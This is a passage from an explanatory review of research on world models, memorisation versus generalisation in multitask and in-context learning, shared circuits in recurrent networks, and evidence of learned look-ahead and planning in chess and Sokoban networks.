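Although competence on some tasks is no evidence of competence on others when all possible tasks count equally, it can be evidence in a single environment, where different goals depend on the same facts. A robot that has to push the sticky door ten times and one that has to fetch a parcel from behind it both need to know how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of simple goals, yet the resulting model in principle contains enough information to work out a good policy for any other goal in that environment.

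The no-free-lunch result therefore doesn't apply to these theorems, because they assume shared structure from the start. Every goal is set in the same unchanging environment, and the proofs show that a competent policy must contain information about that environment. Suppose instead that each of 1,000 goals involved a different door in a different building, and that the doors' probabilities were unrelated. An experimenter could still recover all 1,000 probabilities from a competent policy, but each would be useful for only one goal, and the policy could consist of 1,000 separate tiny models.

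The environment needs very little internal order. Richens and colleagues used a random environment in their experiment, so one transition probability gave almost no information about most others. The environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and a model of it could be a plain table with 2,000 entries. The goals share this table rather than a general law that explains it.

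Sharing this table can still save a lot of space. Suppose an agent must answer 100 either-or questions about each of the 2,000 combinations. Storing every answer separately takes 200,000 bits. But a perfect agent's answers for each combination switch only once, so about seven bits can record where. This reduces the total to about 14,000 bits, plus a short program to read them. A length limit between these two totals would rule out the full list of answers but allow the model.

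The compression argument needs this kind of saving, which arises because many questions depend on each probability. Altair's formulation tests policies across a class of environments and would need some further regularity connecting those environments.

An agent that pursues many goals in one environment also doesn't have to learn everything about it. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. Richens and colleagues give the example of an environment whose state has two parts, *X* and *Y*, where *X* influences *Y* within the same time step. The transition probabilities usually fit the opposite direction of influence equally well, so an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing which direction is correct. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents do need causal knowledge if they must adapt when someone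 intervenes in the environment. Adapting to changed environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

### How much information a set of tasks requires

Adding tasks can increase what a policy has to know, but doesn't always. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines the *task-relevant state* of a set of tasks as the coarsest grouping of inputs that still allows correct answers on every task. If the only task is to tell mammals from birds, two groups are enough. Adding the task of telling wild animals from domestic ones raises the number to four. Adding a task about whether the animal has feathers changes nothing, because the existing groups already determine the answer.

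They prove that adding tasks never makes the required state coarser. They also prove that if a representation merges two inputs that the required state keeps apart, at least one task has different answers for those inputs, and no method can recover both answers from the representation. Added tasks therefore require a more detailed state only if they test new distinctions. A few well-chosen tasks can require a detailed state, while a thousand tasks that test the same distinction require no more detail than one of them does.

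*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies how many bits a policy needs if it may make some mistakes, which counting distinctions does not show. It uses *future-task information*, the smallest amount of information a system must retain to keep its regret below a chosen level on every permitted task. The system must choose what to retain before it learns which task it will face.

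#### The same pairs, different totals

Two sets of tasks can look the same when compared pair by pair and still need different amounts of information. Suppose the world consists of seven independent coin flips. In one set, the *coordinate* family, each task asks for the result of one flip. In the other, the *parity* family, each task asks whether the number of heads is odd in one non-empty selection of the first three flips: *A*, *B*, *C*, *AB*, *AC*, *BC* or *ABC*.

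Each family has seven yes/no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Within either family, knowing one answer doesn't help predict any other single answer. But in the parity family, the answers for *A* and *B* together determine the answer for *AB*. Comparing questions two at a time misses this dependence, which involves three questions.

With no errors allowed, the coordinate family needs seven bits and the parity family needs three. For an error rate *D*, Soltanalian proves that the exact requirements with *k* flips in the parity family and *N* = 2ᵏ − 1 questions in each family are

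coordinate: *N*(1 − *H*(*D*))

parity: *k* − *H*(*ε*) − *ε* log₂ *N*, with *ε* = 2*D*(1 − 2⁻ᵏ),

where *H* is the binary entropy used earlier for random answers. With *k* = 3 and a 10% error rate, *ε* is 0.175. The coordinate family then needs about 3.7 bits and the parity family about 1.8. (These fractional amounts are averages over many independent worlds encoded together.)

The best method for the parity family keeps the three flips with probability 0.8 and otherwise replaces them with three new random ones, without recording which it did. A replaced set gives the wrong answer half the time, so the error rate is 10% on every question.

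The gap grows quickly with the number of questions. With *k* = 10, each family has 1,023 questions, and a 10% error rate requires about 543 bits for the coordinate family but only 7.3 for the parity family. Checking only whether pairs of tasks have related answers would not reveal that the parity family has a compact solution.

Tasks can also share structure that becomes apparent only when some mistakes are allowed. In another of Soltanalian's examples, the world has one fair yes/no fact and one of 1,024 equally likely locations. Each question asks for the fact, but the correct answer is reversed at one location, which is different for each question. Answering every question perfectly requires all 11 bits. An agent that ignores the location is wrong once in 1,024 cases, and if a 10% error rate is allowed, about half a bit is enough. Eleven unrelated yes/no questions would need 5.8 bits at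 the same error rate. Whether tasks share enough for a compact policy therefore depends partly on how much regret the test allows.

#### Unrelated purposes

Soltanalian also proves that when a system has to serve several purposes whose required information is independent, the bits needed for each add up. As with the unrelated simple rules earlier, using one system for all of them saves no bits, even if it is allowed some errors. If the requirements overlap, the saving is at most their *total correlation*, which measures in bits how much they depend on one another. Two purposes that need 10 and 8 bits separately, with a total correlation of 3 bits, need between 15 and 18 bits together.

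### Information without common machinery

A policy can contain the right information in a form that no common procedure can use. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of image encoders, networks that turn images into lists of numbers, on the CIFAR-100 dataset. The two encoders in each pair performed almost equally well on the original task, differing by 0.0036 on average. But one had extra training to preserve distinctions that later tasks might need, and it scored 0.17 higher on average when reused with few labelled examples.

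They then applied reversible changes to the encoders' outputs. The reuse score was 0.41 when every image followed the same convention and fell to 0.015 when each image had its own, although no information was lost. Undoing the changes restored the original score. A patchwork policy could have the same problem on a larger scale, with each part storing facts about the environment in its own format. An experimenter might recover a complete world model from the policy's choices even though its parts shared no machinery.

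The world-model theorems have the same limitation. They concern what an experimenter can calculate from a policy's choices, so they apply equally to a planner and to a lookup table that makes the same choices. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

An agent could even meet the goals in their proof without any planning. It could look up the probability for the transition in question, choose the likelier option, and then wander at random until it had made enough attempts, as Cifuentes's proof allows. It would contain an accurate model of the entire environment but would never compare two routes. Deadlines would make such wandering less likely to succeed, but an agent could then follow stored routes instead of searching for new ones. Evidence of search has to come from examining the agent's internals, and Richens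 and colleagues cite work that reports signs of planning in networks trained without an explicit world model.

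## Small networks trained on many tasks at once

Researchers who train a network can examine and remove its parts as well as observe its choices. The most controlled experiments use small networks and artificial tasks, so the researcher can set the number of tasks and how much they have in common.

Many of these experiments concern *in-context learning*, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input and performs it on a new case without changing its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations can translate a fourth. A network could do this with a patchwork, storing the solutions to its training tasks and using the examples only to choose among them. Or it could have one procedure that works out a solution from any set of examples.

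### From stored tasks to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks to see how this affected what a transformer learned. In each task, the output was the sum of eight input numbers, each multiplied by a hidden coefficient, plus random noise. The network received up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it. The researchers trained the network on a fixed number of randomly drawn coefficient sets, then tested it on new sets drawn in the same way.

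The researchers compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor stores all the training tasks and averages their coefficients, giving most weight to the tasks that best fit the examples. No predictor can do better on the training tasks. The other predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the coefficients directly from the examples. It is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

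A version with one coefficient illustrates the difference. Suppose the training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and the new task is "multiply by 1.5". The examples are 1 → 1.5 and 2 → 3. With the noise level from the experiment, the memorising predictor puts almost all its weight on "multiply by 1", so it predicts 4 for an input of 4. Ridge regression estimates a coefficient of 1.43 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6. More examples would improve the ridge estimate but leave the memorising predictor at 4.

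With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorising predictor. Above that threshold, extra training brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible, although the memorising predictor would have had a lower error on the training tasks.

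Limited storage capacity may not explain the switch. A list of 32,768 tasks has 262,144 coefficients, or about 2.1 million bits at 8 bits each. The transformer had roughly 1.6 million parameters, so at the 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter measured for random data, it could have stored 1.3 to 5.7 million bits. Widening this transformer also did not change the threshold, although making a smaller one wider or deeper did raise its threshold.

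Raventós and colleagues also compared the transformer with a predictor that memorises the list of tasks imprecisely, replacing each stored task with a cloud of similar ones. The transformer did better on new tasks, even when the researchers chose the best amount of blur, so it had not simply stored the list imprecisely.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients to about 65,000 with 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network had to be trained on only a small sample of it. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, as expected if small weights favour short descriptions, but also made the predictions worse.

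### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch between memorising and generalising as a trade-off between how well a solution fits the training data and how complex it is. This would account for why training can produce a generalising solution even if memorising gives a lower training error. The paper covers regression, a classification task, and a simpler task in which the network predicts the next ball drawn from an urn, based on the balls already drawn. Each urn has its own mix of colours. A memorising predictor works out which of the *D* training urns the balls came from. A generalising predictor counts the colours drawn so far, which works for any urn.

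Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. After *N* training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) (*L*_G − *L*_M) − ln 2 · (*K*_M^*β* − *K*_G^*β*).

The first term is the evidence from the data, which grows as training continues. *L*_G and *L*_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks. The second term is the penalty for complexity, where *K*_M and *K*_G are the predictors' description lengths. The researchers estimated these lengths by compressing the code and data for each predictor, and fitted *α*, *β* and *γ* to the networks' behaviour.

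The model predicted the networks' outputs closely with only these three fitted numbers, including under conditions the researchers had not used for fitting. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average.

The formula also accounts for *transience*, in which a network first learns the general method and later loses it. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the evidence for memorising, but that evidence accumulates, and the network switches when *η* reaches zero. If *α* is one half, doubling the complexity penalty quadruples the training needed before the switch. If the additional tasks also halve the memorising predictor's advantage in fit, the training needed rises by a factor of 16 in total.

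Altair's filter rejects any policy that exceeds a fixed length, however well it performs. The model of Wurgaft and colleagues instead penalises length, and a better fit can outweigh the penalty. Longer training or a bigger network can therefore favour the patchwork. Networks with wider layers memorised more, which the model represents with a smaller *β*.

The close fit is evidence that some penalty for memorising rises with the number of tasks, but it does not establish that training penalises program length itself. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge assuming a simple relation between a predictor's program length and its complexity for a transformer, and *β* adjusts that relation for each setting.

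### How much data the patchwork needs

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a similar switch from the data alone, without fitting parameters or estimating program length. They present the urn task as documents. Each of *D* topics has its own frequencies for *K* words, and each training document contains *T* words drawn at random from one topic. The general rule assigns each word a probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has already appeared in the document.

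A memorising predictor, which they call *specialised*, has to learn about *DK* frequencies. It becomes available once the *N* training documents contain more words than that, at around *N* = *DK*/*T*. The general rule belongs to a family of maps with only *K*² parameters, however many topics there are. It becomes worth learning at around

*N* = *K*²/(2*TG*),

where *G* is the rule's average improvement over guessing all words with equal probability. For 32 words and documents of length 128, *G* is about 0.23, which gives these rough scales:

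| Topics | Documents needed for the general rule | Documents needed to specialise |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 | 16 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 8,192 | 17 | 2,048 |

With 64 topics, the general rule is never the better choice, but with 8,192 it is better for a long initial period. Cagnetta and Christensen's transformers followed both scales and did worse on new topics once they specialised. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this loss is inevitable as the data grow, unless something limits the network's parameters or training.

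In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The transformers used two methods. The general method looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence, while the memorising method identifies the chain and retrieves its transition probabilities from the weights. By cutting connections one at a time, they traced the two methods to different circuits.

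They found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorised without first learning the full general method. Between the two, it learned the general method but later switched to memorising. Above the higher one, it appeared to keep the general method indefinitely, because it could not reliably store and retrieve the chains. The higher threshold therefore resembles Altair's length limit, but Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower one to a competition over which circuit forms faster.

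Researchers partly disagree about whether generalisation can last. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for four times as long and found no change in its threshold, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that errors on new data rise during training when there are few tasks but fall steadily when there are many, which is consistent with Raventós and colleagues' result. The time networks take to switch to memorising grows so quickly with the number of tasks that it may be impossible to distinguish permanent generalisation from a very slow decline in a finite experiment.

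The two methods can also work together. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a task on which networks eventually combined stored knowledge with context. This final strategy may have helped in-context learning to emerge earlier. Gibson and colleagues add that, in some architectures, the kind of circuit that normally memorises can also carry out the general method. Success on new chains is therefore good evidence against a stored list, but it does not identify the circuit responsible.

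### Parts reused across cognitive tasks

In those experiments, the examples provide the information needed to solve a new task, but other networks receive only the task's name. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied such networks on 15 tasks based on experiments with humans and other animals. The networks were recurrent, meaning that the units' activity feeds back into the network at each moment. Their inputs were a stimulus, a signal to wait or respond, and a rule input that named the task.

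In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction as input and, after a delay, responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. Both tasks require remembering a direction, and networks trained on both did this with a *ring attractor*, a ring of stable activity patterns, one for each direction. Activity near the ring settles onto it and stays there, so its position on the ring stores the direction during the delay. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates so that the stored direction drives the output.

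To test whether two tasks used the same ring, the researchers gradually changed the rule input from one task to the other. The ring shifted smoothly and stayed intact, so they concluded that the tasks shared it. They call such reusable patterns *dynamical motifs*, and they found others. For example, two tasks that require sorting directions into categories shared a pair of stable states that stored the category instead of the exact direction.

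Removing a shared part impaired performance on the tasks that used it but had little effect on the others. Silencing the units that rotated the ring impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Silencing the units that processed stimuli for opposite-direction responses barely changed activity in MemoryPro. Earlier researchers had found similarly selective damage in networks trained on 20 tasks, and Driscoll and colleagues traced such damage to the stable states that each lesion moved or disrupted.

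Shared parts also made new tasks faster to learn. The researchers trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze them, and then trained only the connections from a new rule input. A network with 256 units learned the task by changing 256 connections, while its 65,536 recurrent connections stayed fixed. Networks first trained on only two tasks, one requiring memory and one requiring an opposite response, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly and as well. Networks with no earlier practice at opposite responses learned it much more slowly or not at all. In the break-even formula, the existing parts reduced the number of connections to be learned for this new task to 256.

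Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times as large, with no noise, and these still shared their motifs, so a lack of space alone does not explain the sharing. However, most of the networks in the study had a penalty on large weights, so a preference for simple solutions may have contributed. The reused parts also do not amount to internal search. A ring attractor stores a direction but does not generate plans or choose between them.

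### Shared pathways learn faster

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, might itself encourage sharing. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) explain how this could happen. They studied simplified networks in which gates open a particular route for each task and every calculation along the route is linear, so they could analyse learning mathematically.

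Suppose a network is trained on 100 tasks, one for each combination of ten input types and ten output types, and all the tasks require the same underlying mapping. The network could solve them all by learning a separate three-stage pathway for each task. It could also solve them all by converting every input into a common form, processing it in one shared middle stage, and converting the result into the required output.

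Gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the error in every task that uses it. A shared middle stage therefore receives a signal from all 100 tasks, while a dedicated stage receives a signal from one. For *M*² tasks, of which *P* pass through the same middle stage, that stage learns at the rate

*τ* d*B*₂/d*t* = (*P*/*M*²) *B*₁² (*S* − *B*₂*B*₁²*D*).

Here, *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the strengths of the outer and middle stages, *τ* sets the time scale, and *S* and *D* describe correlations in the data. At equal strengths, a middle stage shared by all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated one, and the outer stages learn 10 times as fast. The bracket measures the remaining error, which shrinks to zero as the shared pathway solves the tasks, leaving little for the slower pathways to learn.

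Saxe and colleagues call this a *neural race*. Its outcome depends on how many combinations the network is trained on. When they trained each input type with only a few output types, the shared pathway had too small an advantage to win consistently. Once they trained each input type with about 40% of the output types, the shared pathway won reliably, and the network could also handle untrained combinations. They found the same threshold with 10,000 tasks made from images of handwritten digits and 1,600 made from CIFAR-10 images.

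The race is a different pressure from description length. In the example with 100 tasks, the shared solution is also much shorter, at 21 stages instead of 300, but training did not penalize length. The outcome depended on the size of the initial weights. Networks with small initial weights learned a shared representation, while those with large ones learned the training tasks equally well without it but failed on new combinations. The shorter solution was available in both cases, but the networks did not need it to perform well on the training tasks.

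A race could also favour a long mechanism that many tasks can train together over a short one that is hard to learn. This could support a version of the compression argument about shared structure that does not depend on Altair's length limit, but only for networks trained in a suitable way.

There is some evidence for a similar process in transformers. Gibson and colleagues found that, above the lower threshold, adding more chains did not change how long the general circuit took to form, but it made memorising take longer. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that networks first learn what the tasks have in common, then learn the differences much faster.

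However, Saxe and colleagues built the shared structure into their tasks and specified the gates instead of having the network learn them. If the 100 combinations required unrelated mappings, no single middle stage of this kind could solve them all, and the shared pathway would lose its advantage. The race can explain why training finds a shared solution when the tasks allow one.

### Tasks that get parts of their own

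Networks trained on many tasks at once do not always reuse the same parts across tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks, two of which required an immediate response based on whether a second stimulus matched the first. For part of each of these two tasks, the networks used a motif that they used for no other task. The researchers attribute this to how different the required computations were. All 15 tasks used the same kinds of stimuli and outputs, so that similarity was not enough to make the networks share motifs.

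*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* gives a clearer example. The researchers trained 20 networks on five tasks that involved choosing between options. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping patterns of activity, although one with three options needed an extra dimension for the third. In the fifth task, the options appeared one after another, so the networks had to remember them. Because the other four tasks did not share this demand on working memory, activity in the fifth occupied a nearly separate set of dimensions.

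A few such exceptions do not prevent the other tasks from sharing structure. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* found that networks still formed a common representation of the variables behind the tasks when only a minority of the tasks depended closely on those variables. One network can therefore use shared structure for some tasks and separate solutions for others, and an overall measure of competence would not reveal this.

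Separate parts can also be hard to recognise. Driscoll and colleagues found motifs in distinct groups of units when the units' activity could only be positive. When activity could also be negative, similar groupings existed but were spread across the units. Even the test with gradually changing inputs is more reliable for finding shared parts than for ruling them out, because a different path between two tasks might reveal a connection that the tested path missed.

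The researchers also tested learning speed by holding out one of the two matching tasks and then training only its rule input. The network learned the task less well than a network trained on it from scratch. A third task, which required an immediate response in the direction opposite to the stimulus, had an unusual motif and was easy to learn either way.

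## Chess and Sokoban networks

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 22 billion ways to play the next seven. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, has even simpler rules, but there are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and a player on an empty 8 × 8 board, and adding walls multiplies the number of puzzles. Both games are close to ideal for the compression argument because no policy of realistic size could store an answer for every position, while the rules that determine what each move does never change.

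Hubinger and colleagues contrasted chess with tic-tac-toe, for which a few simple rules give perfect play. In 2019, the best neural chess programs relied on search procedures that humans had written. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that, given reasonable limits on computing power, a network without such a procedure would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well. A tree search follows several possible moves and the replies to each, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the most promising move. Confirming the prediction requires showing that a strong network represents future moves, uses them to choose its next move, and compares alternatives.

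### Grandmaster play without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses search. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, and the network learned to predict these estimates. During play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest estimate. No program generates the positions that might follow. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess.

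Memorisation cannot explain this, because the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles and only 1.33% of those puzzles started from a position in the training data. The network probably could not even have stored a table of the best move for each training position. Naming one of 30 moves takes about 5 bits, so a table for all 530 million positions would take about 2.6 billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter measured for random data, the network could hold about 1 billion bits.

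Nobody wrote a search program for the network, but it may still search internally, or it may apply a large patchwork of heuristics. A transformer's layers run in sequence, so later layers could continue a line of play that earlier layers began. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network but kept the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy was 40.5% with four layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, with no further improvement beyond that. However, a two-layer network did better than the four-layer one. Search would benefit from more layers, but so would complicated heuristics.

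Whatever these networks compute internally, it does not fully replace an explicit search. Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with others in a tournament, including Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine that normally combines its network with search:

| Player | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network alone | 2292 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 |
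| Leela with 400 search simulations per move | 2858 |

Leela with search is rated 566 Elo points above Leela without it, so it should score about 96% in a match between the two.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It put checkmate in three moves and checkmate in five in the same top category, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves as almost certain wins and Stockfish agreed. Play in those positions therefore relied on Stockfish's search.

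### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network without its external search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer has a separate set of activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information the network holds about each square.

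"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

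To test this, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly so that the original solution no longer worked. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the run on the original. In layer 10, doing this for the third move's destination reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square that differed between the versions, the most influential other square had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

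They then traced how this information reaches the first move. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between positions, which in Leela are squares. One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Deleting that connection reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

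Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination square. Blocking the heads for the piece making that move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In the example, Leela would use its rook heads to work out what a rook on h4 could attack.

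These heads are shared structure, since the same rook heads work in any position with a rook. However, Leela has many similar heads spread over all 15 layers, which reduces the saving in length.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from activations, to identify the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

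### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the fifth and seventh moves also affect Leela's choice. The seventh seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead, since a probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

The head that carries information back from the third move can also carry it back from the fifth and, more weakly, the seventh. It is most active when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved and the player's next move goes to a different square. Its activity depends more on this pattern than on how far ahead the moves are. This reuse of one mechanism at several depths resembles what Wentworth expected from the recursive structure of search problems.

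The importance of each attention head in Leela varies with the type of puzzle. One head matters more when the line ends in checkmate and another when it does not, and in some types of puzzle no single head has a strong effect. Leela may therefore have several specialised look-ahead mechanisms instead of one general procedure.

Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines of play, so they did not claim to have found search, which would require comparing several lines. Cruz looked for comparison in 609 puzzles where Leela's output did not clearly favor either of two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it compares the two lines, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

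In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues broke a newer Leela network's computation into features, many with recognisable meanings, such as the squares a bishop can reach. They identified the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared only about 13 features, which suggests that Leela evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. The sets are separate partly because the network is designed to calculate each move's score from the activations for that move's starting square and destination.

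### When heuristics override look-ahead

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if its computation had stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from 351 before the first layer to 1082 after eleven layers and 2268 after all fifteen. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, later layers favoured checks, and the final output was the correct sacrifice.

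In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*, using much the same filters as for their 23,601 solved ones. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found that Leela still represented the future moves, and that those moves still affected its output. A probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

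The researchers attribute the mistakes to a preference for safe play. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela's final layers increasingly favoured safer moves. Changing the activations to make Leela respond less to its opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Favouring safe moves probably works well in ordinary games, but it fails here because the puzzles reward risky moves.

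Leela's network also estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player whose turn it was better chances after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A search one move deep, comparing those two positions, would therefore have been enough to find the better move of the two. Leela can evaluate positions and, to some extent, look ahead, but in these puzzles it does not combine the two abilities as a tree search would.

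Lin and colleagues found an even simpler failure. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen. Leela gave a probability of 28.8% to that move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. A systematic search would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

Heuristics remain a large part of Leela's skill, although these experiments don't measure how large. The best evidence for look-ahead comes from hard tactical puzzles. Jenner and colleagues discarded most of their original puzzles because a much smaller network could solve them, and they think that even human players judge many ordinary positions without looking ahead.

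### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. The network is recurrent: it runs the same three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had expected this kind of memory to make learned search more likely, because it lets a network store intermediate results.

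Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one that worked.

To test whether these plans caused the moves, the researchers designed 200 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then changed its activations to represent "no box will leave this square" along the short route and a push in the direction of the long route at the start. When they did this in the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size had this effect 4.1%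 of the time. In a similar test of the player's own path, the success rates were 98.8% for the targeted changes and 27.8% for random ones.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the planning process in the weights of another network with the same design. The network's activations form grids, called channels, with one value for each square. Some channels record planned moves in a particular direction, and small groups of weights extend these plans one square at a time. If a route reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes for the same box compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

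When the researchers repeatedly erased the stored contents of the 59 channels that held plans, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

#### Extra time to think

If the network builds its plans step by step, they should improve with more time. Bush and colleagues made it wait five moves at the start of each level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, its plans predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. At about the same stage of training, the network developed clear representations of its plans and began to solve more levels when given extra time.

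Taufeeque and colleagues report that letting the network process the first position ten times raises its success rate by a modest 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network sometimes gains time by moving in circles before an irreversible push. Its plans changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. A lookup table would gain nothing from such a delay, but a set of heuristics that gradually improves a plan could.

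### How well the 2019 prediction holds up

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that runs its own search. The network does generate candidate routes, discard some and select among the rest while it runs. However, Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires a mesa-optimiser to explicitly represent the objective it uses to select, and it is less clear whether this network does.

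Each move in Sokoban carries a small penalty, so an accurate measure of a plan's value should be lower for longer routes, but the network's path activations do not track length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The 2024 study also reported that the network does not form several plans and then pick the one with the highest predicted value. The network appears to search, but its preference for short routes comes from how the search runs.

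The evidence from chess supports only part of the prediction. Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move, and some evidence suggests that it compares alternatives. But it does not do so reliably enough to find every checkmate in one, and its behavior depends on the type of puzzle in a way that a general tree search would not. Finding look-ahead in one strong network also does not establish Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a strong network must have it.

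The chess networks are also an imperfect test, because their training data came from explicit search. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Leela's policy network learned to match its engine's search results. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a simpler agent trained by reinforcement learning. The Sokoban network fits that description better, but it plays a different game.

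It is also unclear how much of the shared structure comes from a preference for compact solutions. The Sokoban network learned to plan during training, but its designers had already made it apply the same weights to every square and reuse its layers at every pass.

### Larger boards and different rules

The Sokoban planner works in some situations that were not in its training. Bush and colleagues give examples of the planner making sensible plans on boards with extra boxes and targets, or with walls that appear and disappear during play. They also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in one that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

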